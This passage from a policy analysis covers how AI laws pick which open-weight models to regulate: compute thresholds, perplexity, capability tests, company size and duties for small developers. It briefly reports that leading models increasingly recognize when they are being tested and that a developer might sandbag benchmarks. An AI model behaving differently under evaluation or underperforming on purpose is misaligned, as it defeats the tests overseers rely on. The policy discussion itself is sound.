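| FRONTIER Act (July version) | None | Probably none | Safety framework, yearly audit, model report and incident reports, but no verification organization; officials could suspend the model |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Probably none | Depends on whether modified models need their own approval | Needs approval before release |
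| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Probably none | Depends on how the final law treats modified models | Government testing and safety standards; officials could block release |

If the start-up had chosen a much larger original model, its status under the FRONTIER Act would be less certain. The bill counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning, so a lightly altered version of a model above 10^26 operations is still a frontier model. The start-up would be a frontier developer only if it trained that model "using" the required computing power. This most naturally means that the start-up must have used that much itself, but the bill doesn't say so as clearly as California's law does. Even if the start-up did count as a frontier developer, it would be in the lowest tier and would mainly have to publish reports.

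Small changes in the laboratory's training compute or revenue could also change its duties without making the published weights any less useful to an attacker. If it had trained the same model with 9 × 10^25 operations, perhaps through a more efficient method, it would keep all its European duties but have none in California or under the July FRONTIER Act. If it had earned $400 million last year, California would still require reports but no safety framework.

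## Does a power threshold pick out the dangerous models?

A threshold based on training compute picks out the most expensive models, which tend to be the most capable and therefore the most likely to help someone cause a catastrophe. But it is a poor guide to how dangerous any particular model is. It catches some harmless models, and each year it misses a larger number of dangerous ones as developers learn to get the same ability from less training. Image generators used for abuse fall far below the thresholds that trigger safety testing.

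### Counting the operations

Written as a formula, the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token is:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

For every token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. That takes 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25 for systemic risk. With 20 trillion tokens it takes 1.2 × 10^25, and the extra duties apply. The second model would probably be slightly better, but there would be no sudden gain in ability at the threshold.

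Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those, because the idle ones do no arithmetic. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion at a time, which puts its training compute at about a third of the EU's line. Counting every parameter would wrongly give about 6 × 10^25 operations, well over the line. The table applies the formula to V3 and three other open models, using figures their developers published.

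| Model | Released | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |

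The formula covers only pretraining, the main training run. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommend leaving out later fine-tuning, which usually added about 1 percent to the training compute and rarely more than 14 percent. They also point out that people fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so recounting each version would be a great burden. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, counts both fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. An extra 14 percent would push the 100-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens over the threshold.

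Heim and Koessler's advice suited the models of 2024. Developers have since put much more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Leaving that stage out now would ignore more of what makes a model capable.

### The case for compute

Developers have to plan a model's compute in advance, when they book thousands of chips, so a regulator using a compute threshold can ask for precautions before the model exists, such as better security or a date for testing. Ideally, the regulator would look at what the model can do, but Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that people often learn this only after the developer has trained or even released it.

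Compute is also hard to game, because with a given training method, using less of it generally makes the model worse. By contrast, a developer could train a model to do badly on a particular test without making it much less capable in practice.

A high threshold spares almost everyone, which is the strongest practical argument for it. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting chips for a run of 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million, and a run of 10^26 about $70 million. These estimates are optimistic and leave out staff and failed experiments. At the same rate, the imaginary university group's training run would cost roughly $100. Anyone who can pay for a run above the threshold can probably also pay for some safety testing.

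Outsiders can check compute to some extent without seeing a company's secrets, because a cloud provider knows how many chips a customer used and for how long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software could recognize AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use, but nobody had systematically tested it against customers trying to disguise their work. The EU still relies on developers' own figures. Open models are somewhat easier to check because anyone can count the published parameters, though outsiders still have to rely on the developer for the number of training tokens.

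### Why the same ability needs less training each year

DeepSeek V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and did better on most of the standard tests DeepSeek reported, with less than a tenth of the training compute. Only the Llama model is above the EU's compute threshold, so a regulator who looked only at compute would have examined the weaker model.

Better training methods and model designs explain much of that difference. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. At those rates, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take between 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.8 × 10^22 in two years, and the lower figure is well below the EU's lower threshold for general-purpose models. The estimates differ so much that nobody could safely write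 a schedule of future cuts to the threshold into law. If the trend continues, a dangerous model might eventually need only a single consumer chip to train, and then no compute threshold would work.

Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, is a second way to get more ability from less compute. In January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, written mostly by DeepSeek's own, much larger models. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several mathematics and coding tests. Its training took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations in total, including the Qwen model's original training. The EU would also count the compute used to generate the examples, but the passage of the Act that Heim and Koessler quote doesn't mention the compute used to train the teacher model. The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory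 Thresholds of AI Compute* warns that distillation may not be a reliable way around the Act, because the EU can also classify a model by its performance on benchmarks. Classifying a model this way depends on someone noticing its performance in time.

A model can also gain ability while it runs. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and can try several approaches and keep the best. OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, did about as well as the earlier GPT-4o at predicting text, which suggests similar pretraining. But on Anthropic's index of overall ability, o1 scored 142.5 and GPT-4o 127, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of figures Anthropic published in December. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning probably account for most of the gap.

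This isn't limited to one company. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's own index of AI ability rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup began around the time reasoning models appeared.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which an ability that normally takes 10^26 training operations takes only 10^24 with enough extra computing at run time. None of the EU, US and British thresholds the paper examined counted run-time computing or the software around a model. That software can turn a fairly ordinary chatbot into an agent that uses tools and pursues a goal for hours. ARTEX does this for hacking, and anyone can add it to a model long after the model's release.

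The cost of run-time computing is still an obstacle to misuse. Someone who downloads an open model has to pay for the extra reasoning, and running a large model for hours on rented chips is expensive. A government weapons program could afford that more easily than a lone attacker.

### Compute as a first filter

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that compute thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. Governments never explained why they chose 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at a given scale, so Hooker doubts that anyone could justify a particular threshold. The rules also didn't specify how to count operations, so developers could choose whichever method favored them.

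Hooker's evidence includes small models that outperform much bigger ones, such as Llama 3 8B, which easily beat Falcon 180B. Comparing parameter counts overstates the problem, though. Llama 3 8B had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but trained on far more text, so it used about a fifth of the compute. It is still a clear case of a model released seven months later doing better with less compute.

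Hooker was head of the research lab at Cohere, a company that develops language models. Cohere made similar recommendations in its policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*, which also warns that the focus on compute could draw safety staff away from more immediate harms. Cohere would benefit from lighter rules for efficient models, though that doesn't affect whether the examples are accurate.

Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They say more compute usually means better prediction of text, which usually means more ability, which usually means more risk. Each of these relationships is loose, so compute is "a very crude proxy" for risk. But they think Hooker misjudges the threshold's purpose. They want it to identify models worth a closer look, and the precautions a developer must take would then depend on tests and risk assessments.

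Other laws use thresholds this way. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, for example, a platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess the risks it creates. Having that many users gives regulators a reason to check a platform for harm, though it doesn't prove that the platform is harmful.

This is a good answer to the complaint that compute doesn't measure danger, but a weaker answer to the complaint about models the filter misses. If the filter misses a closed model, a regulator can still examine it later and ask the company to restrict it, but nobody can restrict an open model after release. A crude filter may therefore be the only check on an open model.

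Both sides agree that the threshold will have to move, but it is hard to say in which direction. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because models now need less compute to reach the same ability. The same progress also lets start-ups and universities reach the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler would also raise it if tests showed that models just above it were safe, or if society became better at defending itself.

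Hooker suggests a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a fixed percentage of each year's models, ranked on several measures combined. This would keep the regulator's workload manageable, but it would cover only the top-ranked models, even if lower-ranked ones had become dangerous. Suppose the best closed model of one year can help someone make a biological weapon, and an open model matches it a year later. The open model might no longer rank high enough for testing, although its release would make the same ability available to everyone.

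### Harmless models above the line

Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. A model trained the same way today would be far behind the best open models but still above the EU's compute threshold.

There will probably be many such cases. In mid-2024 only a handful of models exceeded 10^25 FLOP of training compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 would by the end of 2028, and that 81 would exceed 10^26 FLOP. The number of new models above each line was also rising each year. A regulator that had planned for a handful of models would have to spread its staff much more thinly.

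Training compute also doesn't reflect how carefully a developer trained a model. If a developer leaves dangerous virology out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, and replaces it with other text, the compute stays the same. Tests could show that the model is safer, so a rule that triggers tests is fairer to this developer than one that imposes fixed duties.

When a threshold covers a harmless model, the developer mostly loses money and time. The loss may be large for a small company, but the developer can still publish the weights once the tests are finished.

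### Dangerous models below it

In May 2025, DeepSeek updated R1, an open reasoning model built on V3. Özcan and colleagues contrast it with Opus 4, a closed model that Anthropic had flagged as possibly able to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and had judged risky enough to need special protection. On general benchmarks reported that July, the updated R1 scored higher than Opus 4, so DeepSeek seemed to have given away a model that was at least as capable.

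V3's main training run used about a third of the EU's threshold, and turning it into R1 probably added too little to reach it. The comparison therefore shows that a model worth testing can fall below the threshold. It doesn't prove that R1 was dangerous. Özcan and colleagues note that the benchmarks don't match Anthropic's undisclosed tests exactly, and a model can be strong at mathematics without knowing much virology.

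A threshold set for general-purpose models can also miss specialized biology models. Heim and Koessler report that tools for tasks such as predicting the shape of a protein generally need about 100 times less training compute than general-purpose models. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a separate, lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether such a threshold makes sense, because data quality matters more than compute for these tools and a threshold low enough to include them would cover a great many laboratories.

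For open models, failing to test a dangerous model is usually a worse mistake than testing a harmless one. An unnecessary test makes users wait a few months, but anyone who downloads a dangerous model can keep it permanently. That is a reason to set a low threshold for the first test of open models and to make that test cheap, so that most developers whose models cross the threshold can quickly show that they are harmless.

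### Testing for danger, or going by company size

Tests of dangerous ability come closest to measuring what a regulator wants to know. They can show that a small model is good at hacking or that a huge one is not. Tests of open models also have to cover versions that the tester has deliberately retrained, as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss did.

Tests come late, though, since the developer must train the model first. They also need specialists, and testers who find no dangerous ability may simply not have tried hard enough. Tse and colleagues add that leading models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, which makes their behavior in a test less reliable. The researchers want developers to test again whenever they change a model's training data, design, tools or method of release.

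A law that relied on these tests alone would also need a way to decide which models to test. Requiring thorough biology tests for every model on Hugging Face would be unreasonable, so a regulator could begin with general benchmarks, which are public and cheap to run. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* combines results from many of them into one score. A developer close to the limit might try to score badly on purpose, so a benchmark threshold would work better alongside a compute threshold than in place of one.

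Company revenue and spending are much easier to measure than either, but they have little to do with a model's abilities. A wealthy bank could build a harmless model for reading contracts, while a laboratory with no sales could publish a frontier model. Spending tracks ability better than revenue does, but a spending threshold would miss efficient developers. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years, so the same training run gets cheaper even without better algorithms.

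Company size is more useful for deciding how much paperwork a developer can manage. A rule could require the same basic safety tests of every developer with a sufficiently capable model, and reserve yearly audits and long published frameworks for large companies. That would at least prevent a dangerous model from going untested because its developer was poor.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different metric, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If a model always gives the correct next word a 50 percent chance, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely words. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

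OpenAI published its models' perplexity on a logarithmic scale, also known as pretraining loss. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that this fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. Pachocki, the chief scientist, wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to promise not to cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. His essay didn't propose a first limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits a week later, with safeguards before each step up.

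Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it reflects improvements in training efficiency. When a developer finds a more efficient way to train, the model gets better at predicting text while the compute stays the same or falls. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator from METR who considers perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason.

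Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can shift the measured loss by how they train the model and format the test. And a limit could push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks might be more dangerous.

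The figures that oaoage reproduces support the first objection. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's ability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it was less capable. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast loss falls at different companies but not the loss values themselves.

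There is similar evidence for open models. In the LessWrong post *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well. Newer ones were still more capable, and their ability rose about half as fast as that of the best open models overall (95 percent confidence interval: 35 to 75 percent of the overall rate). If closed models follow the same pattern, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov stresses that this is far from certain, especially once a cap has forced everyone to look for gains elsewhere.

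OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to control the pace of the most advanced development, and Kaplan is particularly concerned about AI systems improving themselves without human oversight. Perplexity would be less useful for deciding which open models could help a terrorist, because it is an average over a lot of text. Removing a small amount of virology from the training data could make a model much safer while barely changing its perplexity.

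The table compares the four measures.

| Measure | When a regulator can know it | Harmless models it tends to catch | Dangerous models it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Outdated or inefficient models | Efficient, distilled or specialized models, and those that gain a lot at run time |
| Tests of dangerous ability | After training | Few, if the tests are good | Models whose abilities the testers fail to bring out |
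| Revenue or spending | Before training | Weak models from rich companies | Strong models from poor or unusually efficient developers |
| Perplexity | During or after training | Models with broad but harmless knowledge | Models that gain most of their ability after pretraining |

### Stricter limits for open models

The framework by Tse and colleagues sets a lower limit for open models than for closed ones, because attackers can remove an open model's safeguards. It cites evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models, so ordinary use of a large model is an especially poor guide to what it could do without them.

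Tse and colleagues consider a model's ability alongside where people will use it, who might misuse it, and how well society can withstand the harm. Changes in society's protections can therefore justify moving the limit. If every DNA supplier screened its orders properly, for instance, a model with some knowledge of viruses might become safe enough to publish.

The developer then places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even after someone strips the safeguards, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages the release, perhaps by giving access only to approved researchers. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If new evidence puts an already published model in the red zone, its developer can do little, and limiting the damage falls to hosts, security teams and others.

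This framework fits open models much better than a single number does, but it leaves a great deal to judgment. It has no rule for weighing its four considerations against each other, and a developer eager to publish could persuade itself that its model is green. Z.AI's own release of GLM-5.3 was careful, yet within about two months an attacker used the model in the South Korean bank break-ins. The model played a minor part, and the staged release may have reduced other risks, but the case shows that criminals can still use a model released through a reasonable process.

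Özcan and colleagues, writing for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, propose a similar scale for access. Most models would stay fully open. If a frontier model exceeded agreed safety limits but had clear scientific value, approved researchers could download it, much as they now apply for sensitive medical data from the UK Biobank. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment, without downloading the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these options.

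A sandbox is safer than giving approved researchers the weights, because weights can leak. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights publicly online. Medical databases can leak too, but anyone with a computer that can run a leaked model can use it immediately. Sandboxes cost developers money to maintain and don't let a hospital run a model privately, so they preserve the research benefits of openness better than its commercial benefits.

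Government safety institutes would help set the limits under this plan, so a company would not be the only judge of its own model. The institutes would still need to learn about the model before its release, and training compute is the most practical early warning they have.

### Crime far below the line

People have used Stable Diffusion to make fake nudes and, according to prosecutors, obscene images of children, yet training it took less than a fiftieth of the computation that marks the EU's line for systemic risk. Its developers reported about 150,000 hours of training on Nvidia's A100 chips. By Heim and Koessler's figures, one such chip running at full speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so the total was at most 1.7 × 10^23. The real figure was probably lower because chips rarely run at full speed. The model may have passed the EU's lower line of 10^23, but that line doesn't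 trigger safety testing.

GPT-J, the model behind the first WormGPT, took about 1.4 × 10^22 operations to train. At Heim and Koessler's prices, that much computing would have cost around $10,000 in 2024.

Lowering the safety-testing threshold to 10^22 operations would cover both models, along with a huge number of harmless ones. Even a model small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, with a billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, would exceed it. The lower threshold would still miss the add-ons that make an image generator depict a particular person. Training one for 15 minutes on a powerful home computer takes fewer than 10^18 operations, which would cost less than a dollar on rented hardware. No compute threshold could cover these add-ons without also covering nearly everyone who trains a model of any kind.

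Hacking is a partial exception. Attackers benefit from strong models, so some of the models they use may be above a threshold, and testing could show how useful those models are for break-ins. But if the law restricts only models that could contribute to a catastrophe, a model could pass every test and still be good enough to help a criminal rob a small company with outdated software.

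## What do lighter duties for small developers gain and risk?

Exempting small developers spares them compliance costs that could use up their whole budget, but nobody has shown that the exemptions now in force led anyone to publish a model they would otherwise have withheld. The main risk comes from small teams that modify powerful models, because they can weaken a model's safeguards without taking on the duties of the company that trained it. A short report on each modified model would cost little and partly fill this gap in the rules.

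### What compliance costs

Much of the cost of testing and documenting a model stays the same however small the developer is. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo from a think tank that favors strict rules for general-purpose models, estimated the cost of complying with an early draft of the AI Act that did not exempt open models. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, the estimate was about €824,000: €362,500 for internal testing, about €101,000 for outside evaluation, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. For a model trained with 100 times as much compute, it was only about €1.4 million.

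The memo called these costs negligible, at 1.34 percent of the investment in the smaller model and 0.07 percent of that in the larger one. But it assumed that even the smaller model's developer buys its own chips and spends about €41 million a year on staff. Renting chips for a run of 10^24 operations would cost about $700,000 at the 2024 prices Heim and Koessler used. A lean start-up could therefore spend more on compliance than on the training run.

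Simple paperwork is much cheaper. Rinehart (2025) collected official estimates in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Economists working for California expected a privacy risk assessment to take a business 120 hours in the first year, or $6,768 in wages. The US Commerce Department expected a proposed reporting rule for advanced models to take each company 333 hours per year. Industry groups said the Commerce estimate was far too low.

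Rinehart also asked chatbots to estimate the work. For the Commerce Department rule, Claude estimated 1,140 hours and ChatGPT estimated 280, which is below the official estimate. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that chatbots' estimates for an early version of New York's RAISE Act ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year. These estimates are weak evidence of the actual workload, but Rinehart reasonably takes their wide range as a sign of how uncertain it is.

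European estimates vary even more. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) cites €7,500 for assessing one high-risk AI system, while *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites up to €400,000 for full compliance. Both repeat an estimate that the AI Act could add as much as 17 percent to a project's cost. The €7,500 figure, at least, covers systems for sensitive uses, so it is a poor guide to the cost of publishing a general-purpose model. None of these figures comes from a small open developer's accounts.

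The table applies The Future Society's estimates to the three imaginary developers and uses California's $6,768 as a rough stand-in for the cost of a short model report. The two smaller budgets are invented, and the laboratory's is based on its $4 billion of AI spending over three years. The table treats one euro as equal to one dollar.

| Developer | Yearly budget | Full testing and documentation | Short report |
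|---|---|---|---|
| University group | €500,000 | 165 percent of budget | 1.4 percent |
| Start-up | €3 million | 27 percent | 0.2 percent |
| Large laboratory | €1.3 billion | 0.1 percent | Less than 0.001 percent |

A small model that writes passable text would need much less testing than The Future Society assumed, so the university group's figure is an extreme case. But the group has no customers to pass the cost on to, and a volunteer who publishes models as a hobby may have no budget at all. Either would probably keep the weights private if the bill were anywhere near this size.

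### Does relief keep open models competitive?

If only large companies could afford to publish models, they would decide which open models exist. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung warn in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) that high compliance costs could stop small developers from entering the market or force them to leave it. Some might ignore the rules if they thought they were unlikely to get caught.

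This argument is strongest for cheap models. At the frontier, the price of computing already excludes nearly everyone. The Future Society counted only six companies with models trained on more than 10^24 operations in late 2023, before any of these rules applied. Lighter duties for small developers also can't sustain open models on their own. The imaginary start-up needs a larger developer to publish a strong model it can adapt, so its exemption would help it little if large laboratories stopped releasing weights.

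There is no good evidence that exemptions have changed what developers release. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) analyzes a company that avoids regulatory costs if its model is open enough, but the analysis is theoretical. The nearest evidence is a search of Hugging Face for references to the AI Act, reported in *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026). Of more than 4.2 million pages describing models, datasets and apps, only 1,394 mentioned the Act. Nine said that the Act, or part of it, didn't apply to them.

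The researchers suspect that some developers are relying on the exemption for open models, but doubt that all of them qualify, since many models on the site lack the license or documentation that the exemption requires. A search of published models also can't show which ones people withheld.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found one case in which the Act seems to have affected a model's availability. The owner of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 withdrew them, partly to simplify its range of models and partly to prepare for the Act. The developer had filtered much of the sexual content from that generation, so withdrawing it probably did little to reduce abuse.

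### Amodei's terms and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei of Anthropic says rules should exempt smaller companies and less capable models. In an August 2026 post, which the newsletter The Code archived, he wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies while "*advantaging* smaller competitors". He cited California's SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. Both exempt developers below a certain size. Lawfare notes that he has also pointed to the $500 million revenue threshold in the California and New York laws, and that start-ups dispute his account.

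David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate competition from start-ups and open models. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, though he accepts that big chains probably find those rules easier to follow. The comparison is fair only if AI rules are similarly affordable for small developers, which depends on the exemptions.

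Anthropic's support for SB 53 is evidence against the simplest version of Sacks's charge, because the law gives Anthropic duties that most start-ups don't have. But most of the exempt companies don't threaten Anthropic's business. Its closest open competitors train near-frontier models, so an exemption for less capable models would not help them. Anthropic could therefore sincerely support relief for small developers and still gain from rules that burden those competitors.

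The argument resumed in October over a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. Sacks complained that the draft treated models above 10^25 operations as frontier models and would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He has a point about fixed compute thresholds, since more companies can afford to cross them each year. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticized the same draft as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of safety. Both critics could be right, because a law can cover many companies while requiring too little of the most dangerous ones.

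As of 1 December, Amodei's proposals still faced a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

### How a dangerous model could slip through

A laboratory can spend billions before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion within a year without a product on the market. If a laboratory like this published a frontier model, California would require a report on the model but no safety framework.

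New York's original spending test could have covered such a laboratory, but the state dropped it, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The July version of the FRONTIER Act considers spending only for developers that also pass its revenue threshold. Covering developers with either high revenue or high spending would close the gap. The policy framework Anthropic (2026) published in June would use a model's abilities along with revenue and spending thresholds.

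A small team can also make a strong model more dangerous with little additional compute. Williams and colleagues cite research on ways to improve a model after training. Most of these methods raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent of the original training compute. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations might therefore perform some tasks as well as one trained with 10^26, yet remain far below California's threshold. California adds fine-tuning to the original model's compute, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), but an extra 1 percent would rarely push a model over the threshold.

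Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few confirmed cases in which such a modification caused harm. They suggest this may be because it is hard to prove that a particular modification was responsible. The modified image generators people use to make sexual deepfakes are the clearest example of the problem.

A large company might also try to release a model through a small company. California's rule on affiliates makes this difficult, and Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* says affiliates could include major investors. If the large company trained the model itself, it would normally have to file a report before handing the model over, but it could still pay an independent start-up to train and publish the model. *Red Teaming AI Policy* argues that high compliance costs tempt companies to get around the rules, while heavy fines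 encourage them to do so without technically breaking the law.

If the rules count investors' revenue, a genuine start-up could lose its exemption when a large company buys a stake in it. That might discourage the investment that small competitors need.

### Who should answer for a modified model?

Williams and colleagues describe three ways to deal with downstream developers, by which they mean anyone who modifies another developer's model. The first is to regulate these developers directly. A regulator could then act against someone who made a model more dangerous, and honest developers would know what they had to check. But the rules could cover thousands of people and companies with very different resources, many of whom know little about how the original developer trained the model.

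Under "regulate upstream", the original developer must reduce the risk from later changes to the model. It might test how easily people can remove the model's safeguards, or leave a margin of safety for later improvements. This places the work on companies that can usually afford it. However, many of the possible duties, such as monitoring customers or limiting how they fine-tune a model, are impractical once the weights are public. The regulator might also be unable to act against a downstream developer who made the model dangerous. For example, a company that wasn't allowed to train on certain data could set up a subsidiary to do so.

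The third option is to impose no new duties and rely on voluntary guidance and existing law, mainly tort law, which lets victims sue people who carelessly harm them. This puts little burden on careful developers and can deal with harms that lawmakers didn't foresee. But a victim may be unable to find out who changed the model, let alone prove that the change caused the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that New York's law allows a large developer to argue that someone else was responsible. If the responsible party is a start-up with a dozen employees, it could never pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

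Williams and colleagues recommend combining these options. Governments would issue guidance, require original developers to consider likely modifications, and watch for harm before deciding whether to regulate downstream developers. If such rules proved necessary, they would apply only to people who modified an already regulated model and either knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had some other reason to think they had made it unacceptably dangerous. These developers would have to register with the authorities and show that the risk was still acceptable.

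This would spare nearly all small developers, but the knowledge condition discourages them from testing their models. The imaginary start-up may have weakened its model's refusals by accident. If it never checks, it can truthfully say it didn't know, whereas running a test might bring it under the rules. Requiring a basic before-and-after test of every modified version of a regulated model would remove the advantage of not checking.

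### Full exemption or a short report

A full exemption is simplest for developers, but it leaves the government knowing little about what they publish. A lighter alternative to full regulation would require developers to file a short model report and to report serious incidents. For a modified model, the report could name the original, describe the new training and give the results of a basic safety test. A small developer could reuse the original developer's documentation for everything else.

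Even a duty to file a report would be excessive if it applied to every developer. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues counted about three million models on Hugging Face. If each model required a report and officials spent one hour on each report, the work would take about 1,700 people a year. The duty makes more sense for new models above a fairly low threshold of ability and for modified versions of models already subject to safety duties. The university group's model would then stay fully exempt, while the start-up would file a report if its original model were powerful enough.

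Short reports can also become meaningless. Of the 1,012 model pages that mentioned the AI Act, 955 contained some claim about compliance or responsibility, usually in a sentence or a paragraph. Many listed who was responsible without any explanation of how anyone had complied. A useful form would require specific facts, such as how often the model refused a standard set of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning.

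Incident notices are almost no burden until something goes wrong. New York's 72-hour deadline applies once a developer has a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). California usually allows 15 days, which a team without a lawyer could meet much more easily, though an immediate danger to life justifies a faster warning from a developer of any size. Small open developers would probably file few notices, because they rarely learn how people use downloaded copies. But if a researcher told the start-up that its insurance model would now help plan a break-in, the start-up would have to pass the warning on.

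A criminal who strips a model's safeguards won't report the change. A reporting duty could still help if hosts refused to list modified versions of regulated models without a report, because the criminal would then have to file a false one or distribute the model somewhere less convenient. Honest developers would lose a few days to paperwork, but some would discover that their fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals in time to fix it.

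## Can national rules reach models published abroad?

A government can't keep its residents from downloading a model that someone publishes abroad. It can control advanced chips, which may delay a dangerous model by making it harder to train. It can also forbid businesses to use the model, but that mostly affects people who had no plans to misuse it. Only the developer's own government can reliably block a release, and the leading developers of open models are in China.

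Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on Hugging Face on 27 July 2026. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, K3 was then the strongest open model on a widely used index, about three points behind the best closed one. Anyone with a one-gigabit connection could download the files, which took up about 1.56 terabytes, in about three and a half hours.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

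Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, eleven days before it released the weights. By 21 July people were accusing the company of distilling American models, and one of its executives publicly denied it, crediting K3's own design. The next day Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, said the government had information that Moonshot had covertly distilled Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, identifies the model as Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had used export-restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. The Chinese embassy called the comments "entirely unfounded".

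Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and additions to the Entity List, a US blacklist of foreign companies that exporters need a license to supply with controlled goods.

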